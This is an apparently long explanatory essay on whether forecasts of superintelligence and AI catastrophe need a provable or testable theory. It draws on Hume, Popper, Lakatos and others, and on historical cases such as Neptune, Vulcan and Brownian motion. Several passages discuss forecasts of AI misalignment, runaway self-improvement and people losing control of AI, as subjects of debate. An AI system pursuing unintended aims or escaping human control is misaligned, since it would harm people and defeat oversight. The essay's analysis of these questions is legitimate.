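# Does a science of machine intelligence need a theory that can be proved or tested?

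## What does it mean to ask for a theory that can be proved or tested?

The proof-or-test demand is the view that a debate is science only if it has a theory that mathematicians can prove or experimenters can test. In debates about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), people usually raise it against forecasts that machines will overtake human intelligence, that they will then improve themselves very quickly, or that people will lose control of them. Some forecasters reject the demand, while others accept it and point to their earlier predictions that came true.

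Such forecasts drew wide attention in the autumn of 2026. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable" on British television, as Ball reported in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) wrote in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander has given estimates between one in five and one in three. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate with money on the result. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), where he called most of the doom scenarios preposterous and suggested betting on verifiable predictions rather than on which speaker wins an audience.

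The essayist Freddie deBoer goes further and asks for mathematics. In *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, he criticizes the idea of the singularity, the supposed moment at which an AI system begins to improve itself and quickly becomes vastly more capable than people. He complains that no computer scientist has equations proving that this will inevitably happen, and he calls the idea "not a scientific concept". He also argues that predictions of a singularity can't be tested, because nobody has set clear criteria for when one has begun, so nobody could ever declare a prediction wrong. The word "inevitably" sets a high bar, because someone who thinks a singularity is only possible or likely has less to prove.

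The investor Marc Andreessen asked for a test in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that his venture capital firm, a16z, published in June 2023. He called the belief that AI might kill everyone "non-scientific" and asked those who hold it what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. The last question is a practical request for warning signs and does not depend on whether the belief counts as science. Later critics have charged more specifically that arguments for AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable. They include the start-up Mechanize, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and the blogger behind Internet of Bugs, in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*.

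These questions also apply to the sceptics. Andreessen writes in the same essay that AI will not come alive any more than a toaster will. That is also a claim about machines nobody has built yet, and someone who believes in the danger can fairly ask what observation would count against it.

### Hume's two kinds of reasoning

The demand for a theory that can be proved or tested is much older than computers. The Scottish philosopher David Hume ended *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) with a test for any book in a library, such as a volume of theology or "school metaphysics". If the book contains neither abstract reasoning about quantity or number nor experimental reasoning about matters of fact, he wrote, "Commit it then to the flames". Peter Millican, in his *2007 Enquiry Introduction*, reads Hume's whole book as a defence of disciplined modern science and a condemnation of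 traditional metaphysics.

The test rests on a division that Hume draws much earlier in the book. Some propositions express relations of ideas, such as that three times five equals half of thirty, or Pythagoras' theorem. A person can establish them by thought alone, and they would stay certain even if nature contained no triangles. Other propositions state matters of fact, and the opposite of a matter of fact is always conceivable. Hume's sentence "the sun will not rise tomorrow" is intelligible and contains no contradiction, so nobody can refute it by logic. He contrasts the claim that the cube root of 64 is half of 10, which contradicts itself because the root is 4, with the claim that Caesar never existed, which is false but not contradictory, so it takes historical evidence to refute.

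A proof gives certainty only about what follows from its assumptions, while an experiment gives information about the world that a later experiment can overturn. Hume uses an example from mechanics to show how the two combine. An engineer can use geometry to work out the dimensions of a machine in which a small force will lift a great weight, but the calculation also depends on a law of motion, which people learned from experience. Hume says abstract reasoning alone would not have brought them any closer to that law.

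If he is right, the equations that deBoer says are missing could not exist in the form he describes. A mathematician might prove that a singularity follows from certain assumptions, such as how much each improvement in a machine speeds up the next, but someone would still have to observe whether real machines satisfy those assumptions. The same would be true of a proof that no singularity will ever happen.

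Hume's test is looser than its modern descendants in one respect. By "experimental" he means drawn from experience, with or without a laboratory, and he includes reasoning in history, geography, astronomy and politics. An argument from the past performance of AI systems to their future performance would therefore qualify, though it might still be a bad argument. Elsewhere in the book, Hume raises a difficulty that applies to machines without precedent. Someone who sees a single footprint on a beach can infer that there was probably a second foot, because they already know a great deal about human beings. But Hume doubts that anyone could infer anything about the cause of something entirely singular that belongs to no known kind. Much of the disagreement over AI is about whether future systems will belong to a familiar kind or be the first of a new one.

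### The words in the argument

Four terms need to be defined first, each with an example from the kitchen. A *hypothesis* is a proposed answer that somebody could check, for example that a kettle has become slow because limescale coats its element. This can be tested by removing the scale and timing the kettle again, and the hypothesis holds up only if the kettle boils faster.

An *empirical law* is a regularity that people find by measurement, whether or not anyone can explain it. For example, the boiling point of water falls by roughly one degree Celsius for every 300 metres of altitude. A cook can measure this with a thermometer and plan her cooking around it without knowing the cause.

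A *theory* is a connected set of ideas that explains such regularities and yields new predictions. Physicists explain the cook's finding by air pressure: water boils when its vapour pushes as hard as the air above it, and the air presses less at height. From the same theory they can predict that water in a sealed pot, where pressure builds up, will get hotter than usual before it boils. That is how a pressure cooker works. (In ordinary talk "theory" often means a guess, and deBoer uses "theoretical" in this way when he pairs it with "speculative".)

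A *theorem* is a statement proved from stated assumptions. If six guests each drink from one of five mugs, we can prove that at least two of them share a mug without watching them drink. If one guest drinks from her own mug instead, the assumption fails, and we can no longer use the theorem to tell whether anyone shares.

These distinctions affect what would satisfy the demand for a theory. People can test a hypothesis, or rely on an empirical law for years, without a theory. People already disagree about whether a field in that position counts as science.

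Most of the AI systems now in the news are *neural networks*, programs whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Internet of Bugs describes a chatbot as having two parts. One is ordinary code, which programmers wrote and understand. It turns the user's words into numbers, calculates with them and turns the result back into words. The other is a huge file of millions or billions of numbers that the code uses in the calculation.

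Those numbers come from *training*, the automatic adjustment of the weights to improve a score. In its main phase of training, a language model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The *loss* measures how wrong the prediction was. For one word, it is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the word that came next. The loss is 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred, 0.69 for one half, and zero for a probability of one. The training program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Researchers have also measured how the loss falls as networks, data and computation grow. They call these regularities *scaling laws*, which are empirical laws in the sense of the cook and her thermometer.

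*Superintelligence* means a system far better than people at nearly all cognitive work, but usage varies. Internet of Bugs objects that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, conflates beating every individual human at almost every mental task with being smarter than humanity put together. A chess program beats every living player, but people needed many years of trial and error to conceive of such a program and build it. The objection has some merit, and forecasters need to specify which standard of superintelligence they are using.

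### Three disputes about machines

People who argue about the future of AI often argue about different things. One dispute is whether machines can match human intelligence. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, argues that they will, because each of OpenAI's GPT models has been more capable than the last. In 2022 the critic Gary Marcus noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at sums as easy as adding one trophy to two on a table. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and GPT-4 got the trophy sum right. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no compelling reason to think it will do so just below human ability. In the passage Alexander is answering, Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate up a scale. He says that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and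 bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

A separate dispute concerns runaway self-improvement. Riley Harris's *Summary* of a sceptical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad sets out the idea in steps. People build a system that can improve itself. Each round of improvement makes it better at improving itself, so the next round goes further, and after many rounds, perhaps in a short time, the system is far more intelligent than people. DeBoer wants equations for this event. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

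Another question is whether very capable systems would be safe. The main worry is *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Andreessen denies that a computer program can have aims of its own. Ball objects more to how the AI industry has framed the discussion than to the probabilities people assign to disaster.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, divides the case for catastrophe into similar claims about an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and misalignment. These need not occur together. Machines might match human ability and then improve slowly, or they might improve very fast and still do as their owners wish. A system with no more than human ability might pursue the wrong aims and do serious damage. So a theorem or experiment that settled one of these claims could leave the others open.

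To find where the disagreement lies, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to analyse the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They classified each premise as a current fact, forecast, cause, definition or value. They found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones about extinction risk, and when they paired opposing conclusions from different speakers, 82 per cent of the pairs flatly contradicted each other. The opponents seldom differed over present facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree on the current state of the technology and both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they differ on how fast new abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The study covers only one podcast's guests and the reasons they gave in public.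 Still, forecasts and causes are matters of fact in Hume's sense, so experience can bear on them, but many of the forecasts concern systems that do not exist yet.

### Three readings of the demand

The demand also has more than one meaning. It can be a definition of science, under which a claim is scientific only if it has a provable or testable theory behind it. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known definition of this kind. Whether a claim is scientific in this sense doesn't determine whether it is true. The hypothesis about the kettle, for example, is testable but may be false.

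Many people who make this demand intend it as a rule for belief, not just a label. They think nobody should accept a claim that lacks a proof or a test. deBoer comes close to this when he writes that there is nothing like enough scientific evidence to predict a singularity with any confidence. How strict the rule is depends on what counts as a test. Hume describes a man who believes his friend is in France because the friend sent him a letter. The man has no proof and has run no experiment, and few would call his belief science, but it seems reasonable. A defender of the rule can answer that the letter is evidence, and that the man could check his belief by going to France. The rule then means something like "believe in proportion to the evidence", which hardly anyone on either side of the AI debate would reject.

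The demand can also be a condition for acting, meaning that there should be no new laws or limits on research until somebody has a tested theory of the danger. Andreessen slides into this reading from the other two. He first calls his opponents' position non-scientific, then treats it as the creed of a cult, and concludes that such beliefs should not determine the future of laws and society. Each step needs its own argument, because people often act on possibilities they do not believe will happen. A family insures its house without expecting a fire, because the loss would be ruinous and the premium is small. The comparison has limits, since insurers set prices from long records of house fires and nobody has a record of superintelligences. It is also not obvious which side should have to meet the condition. Andreessen would let developers build unless someone can show the danger, while his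 opponents would have them hold back unless someone can show that building is safe.

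## Is a claim scientific only if an observation could refute it?

Karl Popper thought so, and people who call a forecast about AI unfalsifiable are usually borrowing from him. In his lecture *Science* (1957), Popper traced the idea to Vienna in 1919. Friends of his admired Karl Marx's theory of history, Sigmund Freud's psychoanalysis and the psychology of Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. They were impressed that these theories seemed to explain everything, but Popper came to see that as the trouble. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could say that the first man suffered from repression and the second had achieved sublimation. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting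 a rescue. Popper could think of no behaviour that either theory would fail to fit. He once told Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity, seemed different. It implies that the Sun bends passing starlight, so stars near the Sun's edge should look slightly out of place. Astronomers could check this by photographing those stars during a total eclipse and comparing the picture with one taken at night. Arthur Eddington's 1919 expedition did this and found the shift. Popper was struck by the risk Einstein had taken, because photographs without the shift would have refuted the theory.

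Popper concluded from this contrast that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would contradict it. In his view, a confirmation counts only if the prediction was risky, and a theory is better the more it rules out. He chose refutation over verification because no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan disproves it. The reverse holds for a claim that something exists, since one sighting would prove it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of unicorns, which might exist somewhere else even if nobody has seen one in a given place. Popper also accepted Hume's argument that past cases can't justify a conclusion about unobserved ones, and he wanted a method for science that did without such reasoning, which philosophers call induction.

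Popper's criterion is narrower than many of its users suppose. He thought much of what Freud and Adler saw was important and might one day belong to a testable psychology. He also placed mathematics and logic outside empirical science, so a critic who asks for a proof about the future of AI is not applying his test. The criterion requires only that an observation could conflict with the claim, even if no one can make that observation yet. Popper at times allowed that an idea could become scientific, as happened in physics when Bell's theorem made it possible to test a philosophical dispute about quantum mechanics by experiment.

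### What a failed prediction refutes

An observation seldom contradicts a theory on its own. To predict where a planet will appear tonight, an astronomer needs Newton's law of gravity, but also a list of the bodies that pull on the planet, their masses, and some account of how the atmosphere bends light. These are auxiliary assumptions. If *T* is the theory and *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the auxiliary assumptions, the prediction *P* follows from all of them together:

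(*T* and *A*₁ and … and *A*ₙ) → *P*

If *P* turns out false, we can conclude only that at least one item inside the brackets is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to knowledge in general. Quine held that people could in principle revise even logic or mathematics to accommodate a conflicting observation.

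Astronomers faced this choice in the 1840s, when Uranus was straying from its calculated path. *Towards Strong AI* (2024), which uses the episode as an example of scientific creativity, lists observational errors and the pull of an unseen planet among the possible explanations. Astronomers could also have blamed Newton's law. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England independently assumed that another planet existed and worked out its position from the disturbance to Uranus's path. Le Verrier presented his result on 31 August 1846, according to the American Physical Society (APS), and wrote to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory. The letter arrived on the morning of 23 September. Galle's director did not think much of the theory but agreed that the letter created a "moral commitment" to look, as *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016) recounts. That night, Galle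 and Heinrich d'Arrest found the planet in less than an hour, about one degree from the predicted position, or roughly twice the width of the full Moon. By the following night it had moved, as expected of a planet.

Several people had already seen Neptune without recognizing it. *That Star Is Not on the Map* (2021) mentions Galileo in 1613 and an observer in Munich twelve days before the discovery, and calls the find in Berlin lucky. One of the auxiliary assumptions was also wrong. Both men had started from the Titius–Bode law, a rule of thumb about the spacing of the planets, which puts the next planet at about 39 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Neptune is at 30 times that distance. The error happened to have little effect on the predicted direction for 1846. So neither the success nor the failure of a prediction shows whether each assumption behind it is true.

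Le Verrier later tried the same approach on Mercury. The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun, its perihelion, slowly shifts around the Sun. The known planets account for most of this motion, but by the modern figure they leave 43 arcseconds a century unexplained, which would take about 8,400 years to add up to one degree. On 12 September 1859, Le Verrier attributed the discrepancy to an undiscovered planet or a belt of asteroids close to the Sun, according to *12th September* on the history site MacTutor. The planet became known as Vulcan. His colleagues welcomed the anomaly because it promised a discovery, according to PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*. A French doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, had reported a round black spot crossing the Sun that March, but nobody saw it again (European Space Agency, *26 March*). Astronomers kept searching in the brief darkness of solar eclipses, and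 from 1901 they used photographic plates, according to *A Search for Vulcanoids with the STEREO Heliospheric Imager* (2013). Le Verrier died in 1877, still convinced that Vulcan existed (MacTutor).

In 1915 Einstein accounted for the whole discrepancy without a planet. In general relativity, the perihelion advances on each circuit by

6π*GM* / [*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)] radians,

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass of the Sun, *c* the speed of light, *a* half the long axis of the orbit, and *e* a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 circuits in a century, and 415 × 0.1035 is 43. Astronomers had already measured every quantity in the formula, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. Le Verrier's hypothesis was far more elastic. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) gives the condition that Vulcan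 would have had to meet, which is one equation with two unknowns, the planet's mass and its distance from the Sun, so many different planets would have fitted.

*The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) describes diehard critics of relativity who continued to promote Vulcan, and later eclipse expeditions that still searched for it. The tightest limit from the early searches came from plates that astronomers had taken in 1922 to measure the bending of starlight, the effect that had impressed Popper. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) concluded that no single planet could explain the anomalous shift in Mercury's perihelion, but did not rule out a fairly massive belt of asteroids.

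The two attempts to save the theory, Neptune and Vulcan, had the same logical form, so nobody could have told from the form which would succeed. Popper knew that people can always save a theory by adding an assumption, and he objected when they did so ad hoc, merely to escape a refutation. Neptune was not ad hoc, because Le Verrier said where to point the telescope. Vulcan was not ad hoc at first either, but it became so as the searches failed and its defenders found reasons to keep it. Astronomers still propose unseen planets, and the same paper that calls Vulcan a false alarm proposes a ninth planet far beyond Neptune.

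### How long to put up with an anomaly

Astronomers knew about Mercury's discrepancy for more than half a century but kept Newton's theory. Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, thought this was normal. As Bárdos and Tuboly (2025) explain in *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem*, Kuhn held that scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles within a theory they accept, and that a failure usually counts against the scientist, not the theory. Only a long accumulation of failures leads to a crisis and perhaps a revolution. He believed Popper had mistaken these rare moments for the whole of science.

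Kuhn used astrology to show the difference. He pointed out that astrologers made many predictions that plainly failed, so their claims were specific enough to refute. They also had plausible explanations for the failures, such as unreliable records of clients' birth times. But a failed horoscope didn't give them a puzzle they could solve to improve astrology, while an astronomer whose prediction failed could take new measurements or correct the theory. Popper replied that astrologers do solve puzzles, and that Kuhn was replacing a rational criterion with a sociological one.

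In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), the philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to keep what was right in both views by proposing that philosophers judge whole research programmes rather than single theories. A programme has a hard core, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that scientists change when something goes wrong. Every programme faces anomalies from the start. In Lakatos's view, a programme is progressive if it leads to successful predictions of surprising new facts, as when Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to correctly predict the return of a comet. It is degenerating if its defenders only invent explanations for facts they already know. Marxists, for example, predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialized society, and explained afterwards why it happened in Russia instead.

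Lakatos also doubted the value of asking people what would change their minds. He said the question would have stumped some Newtonians as much as some Marxists. Andreessen's challenge to people who fear AI is therefore a weaker test for pseudoscience, because respectable scientists might also have had no answer ready. The question is still useful, since an answer gives other people something to check.

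The weakness of Lakatos's standard is that it sets no deadline. He accepted that a programme may need decades to start making progress, and that people can honestly stick to a degenerating one as long as the record stays public. Bárdos and Tuboly give the examples of gravitational waves and the Higgs boson, which physicists took seriously for decades before they were confirmed. Lakatos offers a good way to compare programmes in hindsight, but he is less help in judging a young one, apart from his advice to record what each side predicted before the facts were known.

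### One mark or several

In 1983 the American philosopher Larry Laudan concluded that the search for a criterion separating science from non-science should stop. According to Bárdos and Tuboly, he required such a criterion to sort the familiar cases roughly as people already do and to show that what falls on the scientific side has a better claim to be knowledge. Laudan reviewed proposals from Aristotle onwards and found that none had won general agreement. He suspected that the sciences are too varied to share a feature that everything else lacks. He also noticed that people who proposed a criterion tended to use it to discredit a target they already had in mind.

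John Norton, a philosopher of science at Pittsburgh, argues in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* (2025) that bad theories pass Popper's test too easily. Nineteenth-century flat-Earthers drew the world as a disc with the North Pole at its centre. This map puts the tip of Africa much farther from the tip of South America than sailors find it to be, so the theory is falsifiable. Dowsers claim to find underground water by walking over it with a stick, which can also be tested, and the German research ministry funded a trial of 500 dowsers in 1986. But some good science fails the test. Cosmologists assume that the universe is roughly uniform on a large enough scale. If space is infinite, no observation can refute this, because a defender can always appeal to a larger scale.

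Norton judges a claim by how strongly the evidence supports it, which is a matter of degree and takes knowledge of the field to assess. He allows that unfalsifiability can be a useful symptom, since it may show that no evidence could bear on a claim or that its defenders are avoiding the evidence there is.

A follower of Popper can reply to the flat-Earth example that Popper also required people to accept a refutation when it came, which flat-Earthers do not. But then the criterion applies to how people treat a claim, so two people could make the same forecast about AI and only one of them would be doing science.

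Others have replied to Laudan by proposing several criteria instead of one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson reviews these attempts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), which he revised in 2025. His own early list has seven warning signs, including belief in authority, handpicked examples, unwillingness to test a theory, and tests that could only confirm it. One researcher compiled 70 criteria from 21 such lists. Hansson finds it striking that philosophers largely agree that particular cases, such as astrology and homeopathy, are pseudoscience, but disagree almost completely on the criteria.

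Hansson also defines a statement as pseudoscientific if it is about a topic that belongs to science in a broad sense, if it is too unreliable to trust at all, and if it is part of a doctrine whose main proponents present it as the most reliable knowledge available. He counts history as science in this sense, and he sees the work of detectives and mechanics as a related kind of fact-finding.

By this definition, a forecast of superintelligence is not pseudoscience just because it is speculative. A critic would have to show that it is wholly untrustworthy and that its proponents oversell it. Overselling is often easy to show, but untrustworthiness is harder. The doctrines that philosophers agree are pseudoscience contradict a large body of better knowledge, and nobody has such knowledge about machines that do not exist. A confident claim that these machines will never exist faces the same problem.

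### Who has to prove what

Popper's criterion gives different verdicts on claims about superintelligence that sound much alike.

| Claim | What would show that it is true | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| People can build a superintelligence | Somebody builds one | No observation, since an untried design might still work |
| People can never build a superintelligence | No observation, since somebody might still succeed later | Somebody builds one |
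| People will build a superintelligence by 2040 | Somebody builds one before the end of 2040 | 2041 begins and nobody has built one |

The first claim, made by an optimist about the technology, is therefore unscientific, while a sceptic's denial of it is scientific. Norton takes this kind of oddity from the philosopher Carl Hempel. "All electrons are spin one half" passes Popper's test, but its denial, that some electron is not, fails it. It is hard to see how a question can be scientific if only one of its two possible answers is scientific.

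The "no observation" in the first row needs a qualification too. Chemists are sure that no element lies between nitrogen and oxygen, even though nobody can search the universe for one. Nitrogen has seven protons and oxygen has eight, and atomic theory allows only whole numbers of protons. A well-supported theory, if somebody found one, could rule out superintelligence in the same way.

The claim is plainly falsifiable if it includes a date, and until that date a critic can only call it untested. A forecaster who moves the date each time it passes is doing what Vulcan's defenders did. Probabilities are harder to refute, because an estimate of one in four is compatible with either outcome, and only a long run of such estimates can show whether the forecaster is reliable. A claim can also be refutable even if testing it would be unwise. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a superintelligence would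 kill everyone, which could be refuted only by building one and finding that it did not.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that people abuse this asymmetry, and he calls those who do "vulgopopperians". They like the example of the swans, and whenever they meet two competing hypotheses they find some reason to place the whole burden of proof on the one they dislike. His main example is a seminar in which two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, criticized his book on the subject and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. All three agreed that superintelligence is possible in principle. They disagreed about these two hypotheses:

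- H1: superintelligence is hard, and human technology will not reach it by 2100 except perhaps by extreme luck.
- H2: it is relatively easy, and within reach by 2100 if progress continues unhampered.

Häggström says his colleagues treated a superintelligence like a black swan and would take H1 as correct until somebody produced one. They set aside all the arguments for H2 as showing "mere logical possibility", including a proposal to scan a human brain and copy its computations onto faster hardware.

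Häggström then imagines an opponent who takes the opposite view. This opponent argues that if H2 is false, there must be a definite obstacle, such as a proof that a superintelligent design could be found only by brute-force search through an impossibly large number of candidates, and that everyone should accept H2 until somebody shows such an obstacle exists. Häggström considers both positions equally arbitrary and thinks people should weigh the two hypotheses on the evidence.

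In a later exchange on Facebook, Dubhashi compared the worry about AI to the fear that the particle collider at CERN would create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström answered that physicists had published strong arguments that the collider was safe, and that nobody had done the same for AI. Dubhashi also asked whether one has to calculate the probability of every crazy scenario before calling other problems more pressing. That is a reasonable question about how to spend time, and Häggström's symmetry does not fully answer it. Treating two hypotheses alike at the start also does not make them equally probable. But ignoring a hypothesis to save time does not show that it is false.

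The word "unhampered" also makes H2 harder to refute. If governments halted the research, 2100 could pass without a superintelligence, and that would not settle whether H2 is true.

In *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong*, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer (2026) posits that current AI is intelligent and asks anyone who disagrees to falsify this with an experiment, under well-defined criteria, in which people succeed and the machines fail. He does not accept individual blunders as refutations, since clever people make them too. Voltaire, for example, insisted that fossils were the remains of travellers' oyster picnics, and Newton stuck a needle in his eye.

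People can run such experiments on existing systems, so Meyer's challenge is fairer than a demand to exhibit a superintelligence. But he doesn't say how many failures would be enough, and a reader complained beneath the post that nobody had ever defined the thing in dispute. Somebody else could also posit that AI is not intelligent and demand that Meyer falsify that. His better argument is the evidence he gives first, for example that chatbots correctly translate a sentence meaning "he sees her" and then clearly explain its grammar. If the burden of proof has moved to the doubters, it moved because of results like these, not because of which hypothesis he chose to posit.

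Another Meyer, Steven, uses Popper to reach the opposite conclusion. His *A Popperian Falsification of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) holds that the British mathematician James Lighthill falsified AI in a 1972 report, partly by pointing out that the number of possibilities a program must search grows explosively. Meyer also calls AI "meaningless metaphysics", although by Popper's standard no observation can falsify a metaphysical doctrine. His one clear prediction, that more and more of the best chess players would become able to defeat computers, was wrong.

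### Events that nobody can stage

Nobody can stage the arrival of superintelligence in a laboratory. Geologists and cosmologists likewise cannot rerun the break-up of a continent or the beginning of the universe, so they work from the traces these events left. Norton thinks the emphasis on prediction has harmed such sciences. When the US National Academy of Sciences defended evolution in 2008, it gave the most prominence to a confirmed prediction, the discovery of *Tiktaalik*, a fossil fish with some features of a land animal. He objects that most of the evidence for evolution was not gathered this way. Biologists collected fossils, compared DNA and mapped where species live, and then asked what these findings supported.

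He is right that evidence can support a theory without anyone having predicted it. But a theory about the past can also be risky in Popper's sense, because it can imply that there are traces nobody has looked for yet. Alfred Wegener proposed in the 1910s that the continents had drifted apart, and many geologists ridiculed the idea for decades. By the 1960s some of them suspected that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. If so, the rocks on either side of a ridge should record the same sequence of reversals in the Earth's magnetic field, in mirror image. Surveys found that pattern. In cosmology, Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman calculated in 1948 that a hot early universe would have left faint radiation at about five degrees above absolute zero. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported radiation at about three and a half degrees, which they had come across while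 trying to remove noise from an antenna.

Future events have left no traces, so the comparison only partly helps AI forecasters. But researchers can study the machines that already exist. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, argued in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) that studying machines is enough to make computer science an empirical science. They likened it to astronomy, economics and geology, whose ways of observing do not fit a narrow idea of experiment. In their view, each new machine is an experiment, because people build it without knowing everything it will do, then find out by running and analysing it. They added that researchers can look inside a program. That was easier with the programs of 1976, which people wrote line by line, than it is with the weights of a neural network.

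Newell and Simon also proposed a hypothesis for such experiments to test, which was that being a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols and builds, copies and changes structures made of them, as an ordinary computer does. "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system could, with the right organization, show general intelligence. A failed program can't refute this, because another way of organizing the symbols might work. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence is, on analysis, a symbol system, and a single counterexample would refute that. Neural networks are the obvious candidate, but researchers disagree about whether a network that has learned to use language is manipulating symbols in Newell and Simon's sense. That auxiliary assumption determines whether they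 should count a chatbot as evidence for the hypothesis or as the strongest evidence against it.

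## How have disputes in physics become testable?

Physicists have sometimes argued for decades over a question that leading scientists thought no experiment could settle, and then measured the answer. This happened with the existence of atoms in the 1900s and, later in the century, with whether particles have definite properties before anyone measures them.

### Whether atoms exist

Nineteenth-century chemists wrote formulas such as H₂O and used atoms to explain why elements combine in fixed proportions. But as the French physicist Jean Perrin pointed out in his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter* (1926), chemistry gave only the ratios of the atoms' weights. If every atom were a thousand times smaller, the formulas would stay the same, so a sceptic could treat atoms as a convenient fiction.

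The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach, one such sceptic, used to ask believers in atoms whether anyone had seen one, according to *100 Years of Brownian motion*. The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald hoped to base the science of matter on energy and the laws of thermodynamics, which worked very well without atoms. In 1895 he berated the atomists for following a hypothesis that no experiment could ever verify, as Haw recounts in *Colloidal suspensions, Brownian motion, molecular reality* (2002). Scientists on Ostwald's side accepted that a picture of tiny particles might help somebody find a law, but thought scientists should discard the picture once they knew the law. Perrin found this attitude hard to understand. He pointed out that people may later be able to observe things they cannot observe now, as happened when they invented the microscope.

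The Scottish botanist Robert Brown had already seen the evidence that eventually decided the matter. In 1827 he looked through a microscope at granules from inside pollen grains and saw them moving erratically in water, never coming to rest. Duplantier (2007), in *Brownian Motion, "Diverse and Undulating"*, puts the granules at six to eight thousandths of a millimetre long. Brown first suspected that they were alive, but then saw inorganic particles move in the same way. Others blamed vibration, evaporation or the heat of the lamp. In the late 1880s the French physicist Léon Gouy ruled out such causes one by one, and he took the motion as a sign that molecules were hitting the particles. One of his articles appeared in the same journal volume as Ostwald's attack, but Haw says it is unclear whether Ostwald knew of Gouy's work.

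Gouy's evidence did not end the dispute, partly because nobody knew what to measure. Experimenters tried to measure a grain's speed, but the result rose each time they shortened the time between observations, apparently without limit. Critics also objected that a single molecule is far too light to give a grain a visible push. The Polish physicist Marian von Smoluchowski answered that a visible movement is the sum of many pushes that do not quite cancel out.

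### How far a grain should wander

In 1905 Einstein asked how far a grain ends up from its starting point after a given time, however crooked its path. According to the Einstein Papers Project, he and Smoluchowski independently made the average squared displacement the main quantity to observe.

To find this average, Einstein imagined a steady force *F* pulling every grain in a liquid in the same direction. By Stokes's law, a sphere of radius *a* in a liquid of viscosity *η* then drifts at a speed of *F*/(6π*ηa*). If there are *n* grains in each unit of volume, the flow of grains is *nF*/(6π*ηa*). The grains pile up on one side, and their random motion spreads them back. This return flow is *D* × d*n*/d*x*, where *D* is the diffusion coefficient, a measure of how readily the grains spread, and d*n*/d*x* is how steeply their number changes with distance. In equilibrium the two flows are equal:

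*nF*/(6π*ηa*) = *D* × d*n*/d*x*

Then Einstein used the molecular theory. If heat is the motion of molecules, a suspended grain is in effect a very large molecule, and a crowd of grains must exert a pressure just as a gas does. That pressure is *nRT*/*N*, where *R* is the gas constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *N* Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as two grams of hydrogen. The pressure has to balance the force on the grains, so *nF* = (*RT*/*N*) × d*n*/d*x*. If we substitute this into the first equation, *F* and *n* drop out:

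*D* = *RT*/(6π*ηaN*)

The last step is a piece of probability. A grain is as likely to be knocked left as right, so its average displacement along any line is zero, but the average of the squared displacement grows steadily with time *t*:

average of *x*² = 2*Dt*

A grain's displacement grows with the square root of time, so it gets only twice as far in four times as long. Displacement divided by time therefore gets larger as the interval shrinks, which explains the trouble with measuring speeds.

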